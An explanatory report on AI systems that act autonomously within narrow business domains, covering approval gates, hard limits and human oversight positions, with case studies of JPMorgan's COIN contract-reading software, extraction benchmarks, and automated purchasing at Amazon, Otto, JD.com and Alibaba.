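# AI systems that act alone within a limited domain, and the human approvals that constrain them

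## Executors, limits and approval gates

Companies have begun to give AI systems single, narrow jobs to do with little or no human involvement. One system reads loan contracts, another orders stock for a warehouse, and others bargain with small suppliers or make payments. Some of these systems are executors, meaning that their output takes effect in the world, for example as an order, a payment or a changed file. An executor's bounded domain is the set of tasks, data, counterparties and amounts within which it may act. Under this arrangement, commonly called bounded autonomy, the system runs freely inside the domain, while software limits and human approvals should keep its mistakes small.

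Several kinds of software can do such work. A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "new invoice" or "duplicate invoice". A language model, which learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, can read a contract or draft an email. An agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching a database and then filling in a purchase form. Many systems also give their output a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which is meant to indicate how likely the output is to be correct. These scores are not guaranteed to be accurate. A score of 0.9 is accurate only if about nine in ten of the outputs that receive it are correct.

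A system can be an executor without being an agent, and vice versa. An old-fashioned reordering formula is an executor if its orders go straight to the supplier, while an agent that only drafts memos for staff to check is not.

### Reading, recommending and acting

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. In office work, these amount to reading, recommending and acting. A system that reads extracts facts from documents, as JPMorgan's contract-reading software COIN does. A system that recommends also proposes an action, and a person decides whether to carry it out. A system that acts carries out the action itself.

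Software can be quite elaborate and still not act on its own. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, describes an example from Bank of Singapore in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The bank's agents read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. Staff validate the memo, and the agents make no credit or onboarding decisions.

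The same software can be an executor at one company and a reading aid at another, depending on where its output goes. If it extracts a payment date from a contract and a second program pays on that date, it is an executor, and a misread digit can make the payment late.

Handing over the later functions also affects how well people cope when something breaks. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that routine performance improved and workload fell as automation took over more of a task. But operators then understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because higher trees fall harder. The finding is about operators who supervise automation in general, so it applies to a purchasing department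 only by analogy.

An executor doesn't need to be very capable to act alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. One of their examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many more tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has less autonomy. IMDA similarly separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of actions open to it. A bounded executor has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy.

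### One stock order, from input to log

A hypothetical wholesaler sells 60 cases of tinned tomatoes a day. Its supplier needs four days to deliver, and the wholesaler keeps 100 cases in reserve, so it needs 4 × 60 + 100 = 340 cases in stock or on order. It has 120. The executor should therefore order 220 cases, which at $15 each come to $3,300. The wholesaler permits no order above $5,000 and requires a buyer to approve any order above $3,000, so this one needs approval.

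The input is the stock record, recent sales and the price list. Suppose someone mistypes the stock count as 12 cases instead of 120. The executor then proposes ordering 328 cases, for $4,920. IMDA describes a similar failure, in which a language model hallucinates an inventory figure with no basis in the data, and later steps reorder far too much or too little. Checks on the input can reject a negative or absurdly large count, but they would miss this error because 12 is a plausible count.

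The executor's language model produces text, which other software then has to convert into a proposed action with separate fields for supplier, product, quantity, price and delivery date. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains that this software maps the text onto a fixed format, compares it with the current permissions, and rejects or revises whatever doesn't fit. This stops garbled orders and orders for products that don't exist, but the order for 328 cases would pass the format check because it has every field in place.

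A hard limit is a restriction that software enforces whatever the executor proposes. Here ordinary code compares the order with the $5,000 cap and a list of permitted suppliers, and nothing the model writes can change the result. IMDA advises companies to prefer hard limits to prompt instructions, for example by blocking a tool rather than asking the model not to use it. However, a $4,920 order still falls under the cap. A hard limit stops only what somebody thought to forbid, and an order of plausible size to a regular supplier is hard to forbid in advance. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) reports the same problem in business software, where two changes to the wrong record passed the application's own checks because the user had permission and the requests were well formed.

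Because the order exceeds $3,000, it stops at an approval gate, where a proposed action waits until a reviewer, who is a person or sometimes a second model, accepts or rejects it. Escalation means passing a case from the executor to a person because a rule or a warning sign calls for it. The rule here is the $3,000 threshold. Zhou and colleagues list other common triggers, including irreversible operations and confidence below a set level. If the buyer counts 120 cases on the shelf and cuts the order to 220, that is an override, a human decision that replaces the one the system made or recommended. An approval gate can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for, but this buyer needs some reason to doubt the 12, and a screen that shows only the product, quantity and price doesn't provide one.

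The approval rate is the share of all requests that a reviewer accepts, and the catch rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects. If 5 of 100 orders are bad, and the buyer rejects two of those and nothing else, the approval rate is 98% and the catch rate is 40%. A buyer who accepts all 100 has an approval rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero. An approval rate near 100% could therefore mean that the executor is excellent or that the buyer has stopped checking the orders. The catch rate distinguishes the two cases, but it is harder to measure because someone has to know which orders were bad.

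A buyer may stop checking orders because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. IMDA links this bias especially to systems that have performed reliably in the past. This is a problem for approval gates, because a long run of good orders makes the reviewer less likely to notice a bad one.

Once the buyer accepts, the order takes effect and the supplier starts packing. After that, the harm from an error depends on whether the wholesaler can undo it. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine the severity of an agent's errors, and warns that actions which create obligations, such as a contract or a sale, may be hard to reverse. A wholesaler that can cancel within 24 hours runs less risk than one that can't, even if both use the same software.

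The log records the input, the proposal, the result of each check and the reviewer's decision. It can't stop the order it records, but it allows after-the-fact review, which means checking all actions, or a sample of them, after they take effect. This review may prevent the next bad order. A list of completed orders isn't enough for it, because an order for 328 cases of tomatoes looks wrong only when compared with the true stock count.

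### Where the person stands

The buyer in this example approves the order before it goes out. A person can also watch orders go out and be able to interrupt, or review them afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual labels for these positions: in the loop, on the loop and over the loop. "Over the loop" also covers setting the system's objectives.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the loop metaphor more confusing than helpful. They instead classify the person's role by what happens if the person does nothing. If the system needs approval, it doesn't act, and they call the role a gate. If the person has only a window for a veto, the action goes ahead, and they call the role a switch. An order that waits for the buyer's click may look much like one that is sent at five o'clock unless the buyer cancels it, but if the buyer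 is off sick, the wholesaler runs out of tomatoes under the first rule and receives 328 cases under the second.

On this account, a check can stop an action only if it comes before the action, and the length of the delay doesn't matter. A clerk who checks the day's orders in one batch before any of them leave can still stop a bad one, but checking even a minute after they leave can only change future orders.

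Human oversight is harder than it sounds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides it into monitoring, deciding and intervening, where intervening may mean overriding one output or halting the whole system. Sometimes there is no time for these steps. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which is over before a person could object, so a person can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that the overseer needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. For example, a tomato order three times the normal size could be a typing error or stock for a food festival next week.

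Reviewing overall performance afterwards scales best, but the reviewer learns of individual harms late. Approving every action gives the most control but takes the most time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* seems to overstate the difficulty when it calls such approval impossible for an agent working through a long task, since Zhou and colleagues describe a mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the user must approve every use of a tool. The more likely problem is rubber-stamping, because requests arrive faster than anyone can think about them.

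In practice, companies mix the positions. IMDA reports how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, sorts its internal IT tickets. An agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a selection. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which include security changes. Even for a password reset, the employee who asked for it confirms the agent's proposal. This is probably a weak check, because that employee mostly wants the ticket closed. It is also common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents ask their own users for approval, which blurs the line between user and overseer.

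### Why a narrow domain should be safer

The simplest reason is that a narrow executor can do fewer things. If an agent can choose only from a few predefined tools, its designers can test them one by one. They can't do that for a computer-use agent, which, as IMDA notes, can take any action that a person could take with a computer and a browser. This reasoning assumes that the list of actions is short. But a single "place an order" action covers every product in the catalogue in any quantity. And if the order form has a free-text box for notes to the supplier, a language model can use it to make promises that the designers never included in the list of actions.

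Narrow work also repeats, which makes errors measurable. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So 3,000 orders without an error justify claiming an error rate below about 1 in 1,000, but no lower. Even that claim holds only if future orders resemble past ones and someone would have noticed any bad orders. Surplus tomatoes are easy to see, but a misread contract clause may go unnoticed until a dispute years later.

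If each action can cost at most *C*, and the executor takes *N* actions before anyone notices a fault, the direct loss can reach *C* × *N*. At $5,000 an order and 200 orders a day, a fault that lasts three days could commit the wholesaler to $3 million, so the wholesaler also needs a cap on the daily or weekly total. This matters more for software than for people, because a hundred buyers rarely make the same mistake on the same morning, but one faulty executor can repeat it on every order.

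A spending cap also limits only spending. If the stock record had shown 1,200 cases instead of 120, the executor would have ordered nothing, stayed within its limits and left the shelf empty in two days. A $50 purchase can also carry contract terms that cost far more.

### What companies mean by "autonomous"

Companies use "autonomous" and "automated" so loosely that readers can tell little from the words alone about who does the work. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for drive-through orders and reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found, in its order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), that "non-intervention" meant only that the restaurants' own staff had not intervened. Off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, entered every order in the first version of Presto's own technology and about 70% in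 a later version. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The US Justice Department has charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app nate, with fraud (Fortune, 2025). The app let customers "skip the checkout", but prosecutors allege that the share of purchases it automated was "effectively zero percent" and that human workers, mostly overseas, processed the transactions by hand.

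The question to ask about any such product is which actions take effect without a person anywhere having handled them, and what share of the total they make up. The SEC found that in October 2022 a senior executive at Presto told colleagues not to talk to customers about an automation rate, because it implied that nobody was supervising, "which isn't true".

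## COIN, JPMorgan's contract-reading software

COIN, short for Contract Intelligence, is software that JPMorgan Chase built to read its commercial loan contracts. It is a useful case because the bank published figures for it, and later writers have greatly exaggerated them.

### What the bank reported

In *Redefining the Financial Services Industry*, a letter in JPMorgan Chase's annual report for 2016, Matt Zames, then the bank's chief operating officer, wrote that COIN could extract 150 attributes from 12,000 commercial credit agreements a year "in seconds", compared with as many as 360,000 hours of manual review. A credit agreement is the contract that sets the terms of a business loan, and an attribute is a single field in it, such as the maturity date. Zames added that misread contracts caused about 80% of loan servicing errors, but didn't specify whether he meant JPMorgan's errors or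 the industry's.

According to Zames, COIN used unsupervised machine learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. This method can group similar clauses but can't identify which group contains the interest terms, so someone at the bank presumably had to name the groups. Harvard D3's *JP Morgan COIN* (2018), a student's post, says the software sorts clauses into about 150 attributes and that the bank was "tight-lipped" about the details.

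Dividing 360,000 hours by 12,000 agreements gives 30 hours per agreement, or 12 minutes for each of 150 fields, which seems slow. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models extract fields from PDF documents, and had people do the same work to produce an answer key. The people took 2.9 hours to extract 13 fields from each of ten credit agreements, or about 1.3 minutes per field. At that pace, 150 fields would take a little over three hours. The bank's fields may have been harder, or its 30 hours may have included second checks and typing the values into other systems. Zames also wrote "as many as", so 30 hours is the top of a range.

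The 360,000 hours are the time the work took before COIN, not a measured saving. The saving would be that figure minus any time people still spend checking and correcting COIN's output.

### How the figures changed in the retelling

Most people know COIN from a Bloomberg story of February 2017. The version in ThinkAdvisor (2017) said that contract reading had taken 360,000 hours of work a year "by lawyers and loan officers" until COIN went online the previous June. It dropped the words "as many as" before the figure. The Star's version, *JPMorgan marshals an army of developers to automate high finance*, attributed all 360,000 hours to lawyers, which matters to anyone converting the figure into legal jobs.

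Later accounts departed further from Zames's letter in their claims about accuracy. Zames gave the share of servicing errors that came from misread contracts, and suggested COIN could therefore have far-reaching effects. ThinkAdvisor's version called the software "less error-prone", without giving a figure. According to ABA Journal's *JPMorgan Chase uses tech to save 360,000 hours of annual work*, the bank said COIN had already helped reduce servicing mistakes. The Harvard D3 post cites the annual report for the claim that COIN is more accurate than human lawyers, but Zames's letter contains no such comparison. Aktagon's *How JPMorgan Uses AI to Save 360,000 Legal Hours a Year* (2026) credits COIN with "reducing compliance errors by 80%".

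Aktagon's figure looks like a misreading of Zames's 80%. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 servicing errors a year, 800 of them because someone misread a contract. If software prevents half of those 800, total errors fall by 40%. They fall by 80% only if the software prevents every misreading and adds no errors of its own.

### From a wrong field to a wrong action

All these sources describe extraction, and none describes COIN deciding whether to lend, how much or at what price. The bank and the borrower have normally settled those questions by the time there is an agreement to read.

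A wrong field can still cause damage later, in loan servicing. Once a bank has made a loan, servicing it means calculating interest, sending bills, collecting payments and checking that the borrower keeps to the contract's conditions. Each step relies on values from the agreement. If servicing software takes those values straight from the extraction software, the extraction software is part of an executor.

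A hypothetical $50 million loan has a margin of 2.75%, which the lender charges on top of a benchmark interest rate. The extraction software returns 2.25%. The billing software then calculates correctly from the wrong margin and undercharges the borrower by $250,000 a year. Like the wholesaler's mistyped stock count, 2.25% is too ordinary for an input check to catch. An overcharged borrower would probably complain about the first bill, but an undercharged one has less reason to, so the mistake could last until someone rereads the contract.

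Software can make the same kind of mistake with conditions on the borrower's conduct. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long credit agreements, includes one about the debt level below which a borrower may make unlimited investments and restricted payments, such as dividends. The correct limit is 3.25 to 1, but an agreement can contain several similar tables, only one of which has the right number. If software took 3.75 from another table, a bank relying on it would not object when a borrower at 3.5 paid a dividend that the contract forbids.

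### What 99% accuracy would mean

COIN would produce 1.8 million fields a year if it extracted 150 from each of 12,000 agreements. Nobody outside the bank knows how many are right. If 99% were, which is only an assumption, 18,000 would be wrong, an average of 1.5 per agreement.

If errors were also independent of one another, about 22% of agreements would have no errors (0.99^150). In practice, errors probably cluster in badly scanned or oddly drafted contracts, so more agreements would have no errors and a few would have many. To get 99% of agreements entirely right, assuming independent errors, the software would need to be right on about 99.993% of fields, which allows about 120 errors a year.

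Most of the 18,000 errors might be harmless. A slightly wrong contract title is unlikely to cost anyone money, while the margin affects every bill. Suppose 10 of the 150 fields determine what the borrower pays. If errors were spread evenly, those ten fields would contain 1,200 of them. If the software were instead right only 90% of the time on those ten and about 99.6% of the time on the rest, they would contain 12,000. Both systems would be 99% accurate overall, but a bank would much rather have the first.

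### How accurately current models extract contract terms

Recent tests suggest that errors do cluster in fields about money. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had six models extract 26 fields from 24 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. At least two lawyers labelled each contract, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company whose own model, Olava Extract, came first of the six.

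Each field was scored with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of the values a model returns that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of the values in the contract that it finds. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a model needs high precision and high recall to score well. A perfect score is 1.

| Field | Lowest F1 of the six models | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 0.970 | 0.990 |
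| Governing law | 0.923 | 0.977 |
| Payment term | 0.475 | 0.895 |
| Total contract value | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Payment frequency | 0.400 | 0.629 |
| Annual contract value | 0.250 | 0.476 |

The models were nearly perfect at identifying who signed a contract but poor at working out its annual value. Some of that gap may come from the scoring. The researchers didn't convert currency amounts to a common format, so a correct amount written differently could be marked wrong unless the model also quoted the right passage. Finding an annual value may also require adding several sums rather than copying one. With only 24 contracts, a few answers can change a field's score a lot. None of the 26 fields is an interest rate, so the results bear only indirectly on loan margins.

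Precision and recall also matter separately, because a missing value and an invented one have different consequences. If the margin is blank, the billing software can stop and someone can look it up, but if it is invented, the bill goes out with the wrong margin. Across all fields, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 90% of the values in the contracts and Olava Extract found 87%, but about 31% of the values GPT-5.4 returned were wrong, compared with 19% for Olava Extract. Olava Extract's pattern of errors is probably safer for unsupervised use.

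ExtractBench comes closer to COIN's task, since its ten credit agreements average 137 pages. Two of Google's models and two of OpenAI's got between 81% and 87% of the 13 fields right. Both of Anthropic's models scored zero only because Anthropic's service rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. If the best of these rates held for 150 fields in each of 12,000 agreements a year, about 235,000 fields would be wrong annually.

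It might not hold, because longer forms were much harder. When Ferguson and colleagues asked for 369 fields from company financial filings, no model produced a usable file for any of the seven documents. Some returned nothing, and others made formatting errors that left the file unreadable. Ordinary software can at least detect this kind of failure. COIN's 150 fields fall between the numbers used in the two tests, and a company could try asking for them in small batches.

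Each provider also offers a mode that forces a model's output into the required format, but this mode didn't reliably make the contents more accurate. On the credit agreements, GPT-5 dropped from 87% to 70% with it, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 85% to 88.5%.

CorpFin, which includes newer models, has a test set of 858 questions about 43 credit agreements. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, answered 73% correctly. Opus 4.5, one of the models in ExtractBench, got about 65%, so current models would probably do somewhat better on the other tests too. The CorpFin score covers more than extraction, though. Some questions ask for a plain fact, such as the name of the borrower's lawyers, while others need a calculation, a definition from another part of the contract, or an opinion on whether a term is unusual for the market. *KG-QAGen* (2025), another benchmark, also uses credit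 agreements because the relevant information is scattered across cross-referenced sections.

Vals AI has since retired CorpFin as "saturated". *Investing in Vals*, by a16z, an investor in the company, says this was because the benchmark no longer separated the models well enough. The top ten are within five percentage points of each other, but all of them still get more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

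None of this shows how accurate COIN was, and it could have been better or worse than the language models in these tests. It read one bank's loan agreements, which may be more alike than contracts from many different companies, and its designers could tune it to those 150 fields. It also predates the models tested.

### What JPMorgan has not published

JPMorgan doesn't appear to have published an error rate for COIN, overall or for any single field, or for the lawyers and loan officers who did the work before. Without both rates, nobody outside the bank can test the claim that the software is "less error-prone". The bank could measure them by having lawyers independently label a random sample of agreements, much as Lincoln and colleagues did, and then comparing those labels with the results from COIN and the old manual process.

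How people check COIN's output is also unclear. They might review every field, a sample, or only the fields with low confidence scores. The choice affects both savings and safety. Spending one minute on each of 1.8 million fields would take 30,000 hours a year, only a twelfth of the original 360,000. The bank also hasn't explained whether COIN's values go straight into its servicing systems, so outsiders can't tell whether COIN is part of an executor.

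### The tools that came later

JPMorgan's recent accounts of its AI focus on other tools. The chief operating officer's April 2026 *Letter to Shareholders* (Piepszak, 2026) names LLM Suite and an agent called Employee Assistant, but not COIN. (JPM Coin, which the bank launched on a public blockchain in 2025, is a form of digital money and is unrelated to COIN.) The bank may have retired COIN, absorbed it into something else or simply stopped talking about it.

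LLM Suite is JPMorgan's internal portal for using language models. By June 2025 more than 200,000 employees were using it for work including legal tasks, according to Arizent's *JPMorganChase's LLM Suite Wins American Banker's 2025 Innovation of the Year Award* (2025). Derek Waldron, who led its development, said in American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* that the bank vets each model before adding it and lets staff choose among them, partly because some are better at analysing complex documents. JPMorganChase also lists an October 2024 paper by its researchers on a method that compares a contract with its template and describes the differences in ordinary language.

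An employee who asks LLM Suite about a contract will normally see the answer before anything happens, but the output of a system that fills in 1.8 million fields may be used before anyone sees it. Employee Assistant does more than answer questions. Piepszak writes that it helps staff "take action across the firm", but doesn't list the actions or the approvals they need. The bank is more cautious where money moves. Its payment agents have so far made only simulated currency trades, as Singh reports in *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals*, and it doesn't let customers' own agents log in to their accounts, according to Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

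Rohrbaugh and Petno (2026), who head JPMorgan's commercial and investment bank, report in *Letter to Shareholders* that AI let the bank screen more than twice as many transactions with half as many manual checks, or less than a quarter as many checks per transaction. This is the closest thing to a recent figure on human checking. They do not report how many bad transactions got through.

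## Automated purchasing, from forecast to order

Unlike COIN, which reads contracts, purchasing software often both works out how much of a product to buy and sends the order to the supplier. Large online retailers have run executors of this kind for about a decade, and some have published how the systems work and what happened to the retailers' inventory.

### How a forecast becomes an order

The software first forecasts demand. A useful forecast gives a range of possible sales and the probability of each, because the retailer needs to know how far off the forecast could be. From the forecast, the software sets an order-up-to level, also called a base-stock level, which is the total stock the retailer wants on the shelf and on the way after ordering. The software orders the difference between that level and the current total, or nothing if the retailer has enough. The 340 cases of tomatoes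 in the wholesaler example were an order-up-to level, with a reserve of 100 cases that the wholesaler had simply picked.

Software can calculate the reserve instead. Suppose a shop decides each morning how many units of a product to stock for the day. It makes a profit *p* on each unit it sells, and each unsold unit costs it *h* to hold. One more unit earns *p* if demand exceeds the current stock and costs *h* if it doesn't. If *F* is the probability that the current stock covers demand, adding a unit raises expected profit as long as *p*(1 − *F*) is greater than *hF*. The two are equal when *F* = *p*/(*p* + *h*), which is called the critical fractile.

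With *p* = $4 and *h* = $1, the critical fractile is 4/5, so the shop should stock enough to cover demand on 80% of days. If daily demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and deliveries arrive immediately, the target stock is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 units. A shop with 30 units left orders 87. If the profit were $1 and the holding cost $4, the target would be 83, because a missed sale would cost less than a leftover unit.

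People tend to miss these targets. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) summarises experiments in which participants ordered too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones, possibly because they started from average demand and didn't adjust far enough. A shop that stocked 100 units instead of 117 would make only about 3% less, averaging about $360 a day instead of $372. Recovering that 3% on one product would hardly justify the software, but a retailer with a million products can use the same formula on all of them.

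Delivery delays raise the target. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, a paper on ordering at the Chinese retailer JD.com, give the standard formula:

target = *μ*(*R* + *L*) + *zσ*√(*R* + *L*)

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of daily demand, *R* is the number of days between orders, *L* is the delivery time in days, and *z* is 0.84 for a critical fractile of 80%. If the shop orders daily and waits three days for delivery, it needs 400 + 0.84 × 20 × 2, or about 434 units. Expected demand is four times as large as before, but the reserve only doubles, because days of high and low demand partly cancel out. This assumes that demand is independent from day to day. A heatwave that raises sales of cold drinks on all four days would use up the reserve quickly.

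### What a data error does to the order

If a stray zero turns the forecast mean from 100 into 1,000, the same formula gives a target of 1,017. If the mistake also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, as confusing boxes with single items would, the target is 1,168.

With immediate delivery and a target of 1,017, the shop sells about 100 units, earns $400 and pays $917 for the leftovers. It loses $517 on a day when it would normally make $372. With three-day delivery, the target rises to 4,034 and the shop has 3,600 units too many.

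For goods that don't spoil quickly, subtracting existing stock limits the damage from an inflated forecast. Even if nobody corrects the forecast, the next day's order only replaces the 100 units sold, so the shop places one enormous order rather than one every day. Once somebody corrects it, the software orders nothing for more than a week. A fault that removes outstanding orders from the record is worse in this respect, because the software calculates the same shortage and orders for it again every day until the first delivery arrives.

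A cap on order size would block the order for 1,017 units, but neither it nor the wholesaler's spending cap would block an order that is too small. If the mean falls from 100 to 10, the target is 27, and the shop sells out early and makes $108. This error costs less per day than the overorder but may last longer, because the sales record now shows 27 units a day and a forecast based on sales could underestimate demand. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba deals with this problem by using the time a product ran out to estimate how much customers would have bought that day.

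### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of each product to buy, when and at what price. In 2012 the company's leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Employees called the effort Project Yoda. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, found that textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in high volume but failed for products that sold occasionally. Amazon had 20 million products to forecast. Herbrich's team tested each new method by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's staff had ordered.

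When the predictions were good enough, Amazon added them to the vendor managers' ordering tools, where the software only recommended orders. In 2015 Amazon renamed the project Hands off the Wheel, and the software began to place orders by default. At first managers could still override it easily, former and current employees told Bloomberg for a 2018 story published in the Los Angeles Times, *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*. For example, if a brand told its vendor manager about a coming advertising campaign, the manager could raise the order to meet demand the software could not predict.

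Amazon then discouraged overrides as the forecasts improved, and later required anyone who overrode the software to justify the decision, which made people reluctant to override it. Kantrowitz adds that senior leaders set high targets for the share of actions employees should leave entirely to the software, and that some manual changes needed a category manager's approval. Neither account dates each of these steps or reports the target percentages.

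So Amazon ended up requiring approval for human corrections but not for the software's orders. This makes sense if most overrides make orders worse, which experiments have studied. The target for untouched orders can't show whether they do, because the share of untouched orders is a kind of approval rate and is ambiguous in the same way. It also rises when managers worry about having to explain themselves.

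Automation also reduced the attention each product could get. According to a second excerpt in TheWrap, Herbrich said that a vendor manager who once handled a few hundred products now handled 10,000 to 100,000. An Amazon spokesperson said that these numbers were only an example. If they are even roughly right, a manager working 40 hours a week has between 1.4 and 14 seconds a week for each product. One former employee knew of categories whose staff had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years. In Kantrowitz's view, published on Amazon's website, the purpose was to free staff to build new products. Many vendor managers did move to such jobs, but those who remained could not check every order.

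Amazon's automated purchasing program continued after the people who started it had left. In 2022 two Amazon vice presidents gave a talk on "hands-off-the-wheel automation," which, according to Amazon Science, decides what to buy, how much, and where to put it.

### White socks and clear backpacks

Two of Amazon's forecasting failures are public because people who ran the systems told journalists about them. In the first, the software produced no forecasts for some basic fashion products, including white socks. Herbrich couldn't believe that white socks were hard to predict and ordered a review of the inputs. The review found that Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings or unusual spellings of the same colours. Presumably this split the sales history of a single sock across several categories, each with too little data. Amazon standardised the colours, and the forecasts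 returned to normal.

Herbrich used the case to explain that vendor managers now had to work out which input was wrong instead of typing in how many units to buy. Correcting the input is better when it works, because a clean colour list fixes every later forecast that uses it, while an override fixes only one order. But somebody has to notice the problem first, which is easier when a forecast is missing than when it is 30% too high.

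The second failure involved clear backpacks. Abishek Gupta, a director in Amazon's supply chain division, told Inside Retail that the company kept finding forecast errors for them all over the United States. The software had missed the effect of Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, whose fans needed see-through bags that stadiums would allow in. Accurate records of past sales would not have prevented the errors, because the reason for the new demand lay outside the sales history.

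An override ought to help in a case like this. A buyer with a ticket to the concert might have known about the bag rules, much as a vendor manager might know about an advertising campaign. But the forecasting model that Gupta described covers more than 400 million items, and somebody would have had to connect the concert with one of them.

Neither story includes a figure for lost sales or surplus stock. Amazon people chose to talk about both failures, so the stories show how such systems go wrong but not how often.

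### Otto and Blue Yonder

The German online retailer Otto became the standard example of purchasing without people after The Economist wrote about it in April 2017 (reprinted in BusinessMirror). Otto wanted fewer returns, and had found that customers were more likely to send goods back when delivery took longer than two days, perhaps because they had seen the product for less in a shop in the meantime. Customers also disliked getting one order in several parcels. Otto didn't stock other brands' products, so it usually had to choose between a late delivery and a split one. If it could predict a week ahead what people would buy, it could have the goods ready.

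Otto automated purchasing with software from Blue Yonder, a company it held a stake in. The software analysed about 3 billion past transactions and 200 variables, including website searches and the weather. According to the article, it predicted with 90% accuracy what would sell within 30 days, and Otto let it buy about 200,000 items a month from other brands without human intervention. Surplus stock fell by a fifth, and customers returned over 2 million fewer items a year.

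The article doesn't say who supplied these numbers. They presumably came from Otto or Blue Yonder, both of which would benefit from a success story. Harvard's *Autonomous Stock Replenishment at Online Retailer OTTO* (2018), a student's post, repeats the 90% and the fall of a fifth, but it takes both from The Economist, so it isn't independent support. It also misreports the fall in surplus stock as a 20% cut in inventory levels. If surplus goods made up a tenth of Otto's stock, cutting the surplus by a fifth would reduce total stock by only 2%.

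The returns figure is hard to reconcile with the number of purchases. At 200,000 items a month, the software bought 2.4 million a year. For returns to fall by more than 2 million as a direct result, nearly every item it bought would have had to prevent a return. This could be true if one item arriving on time can keep a whole order from being returned, or "items" might mean product lines in one figure and single units in the other. Otto may also have used the forecasts for more than these purchases.

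Otto could have let the software order a random half of its products, left the other half to its buyers, and compared returns and surplus stock. The article reports only a change over time, with no starting level and no control group, so a shift in Otto's sales or faster parcel delivery could explain part of it. The 90% figure is also hard to judge without knowing what counted as a correct prediction or how often Otto's buyers were right.

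There is less reason to doubt that Otto's software placed the orders than to doubt the size of the gains. The case is therefore good evidence that a retailer was willing to let software place orders without human approval in 2017, but weak evidence of how much the retailer gained.

### Software that learns its own targets

Otto's software and the shop's formula both focus mainly on forecasting. Newer systems learn to make ordering decisions directly, usually through reinforcement learning. Such a system tests ordering rules in a simulation built from past demand, receives a score for each result, and adjusts the rules to improve its score.

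JD.com started with a related method, a neural network trained to imitate the orders that would have been best in hindsight. *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 trial in which sales managers could accept, change or ignore each proposed order. In May they accepted about 14% of order value unchanged, and by July the share had risen by nearly 57 percentage points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the managers had been won over. They may well be right, but the algorithm team was in close contact with the managers throughout, and their acceptance doesn't show that the orders were accurate. JD.com also held less stock of these products, relative to sales, than of similar ones that managers ordered by hand. This is better evidence that the orders were good, although a retailer can also reduce its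 stock by running out more often.

Alibaba made its purchasing software's orders final. *AI vs. human buyers* (2023) explains that buyers could previously ignore the software's recommendations. In a contest with its buyers from August 2020 to November 2021, the software did well with slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. During pandemic disruptions, the buyers placed larger orders than the software, but their products still sold out more because they didn't allow for the extra time suppliers needed to fill large orders. Alibaba gave the software all slow-moving products. People kept the top sellers, and products with frequent promotions still needed someone to coordinate with the marketing department.

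Xie and colleagues report that since October 2025 a single learned policy has managed restocking for everything that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Most of these researchers work at Alibaba or at universities that collaborated with it.

Their main idea is to keep the old formula and let the software learn one part of it. When a neural network chooses order quantities directly, it can make obvious blunders, such as placing a large order for a product that is already overstocked. In DeepStock the network chooses a target, and ordinary arithmetic does the rest:

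order = max(learned target − stock on hand and on the way, 0)

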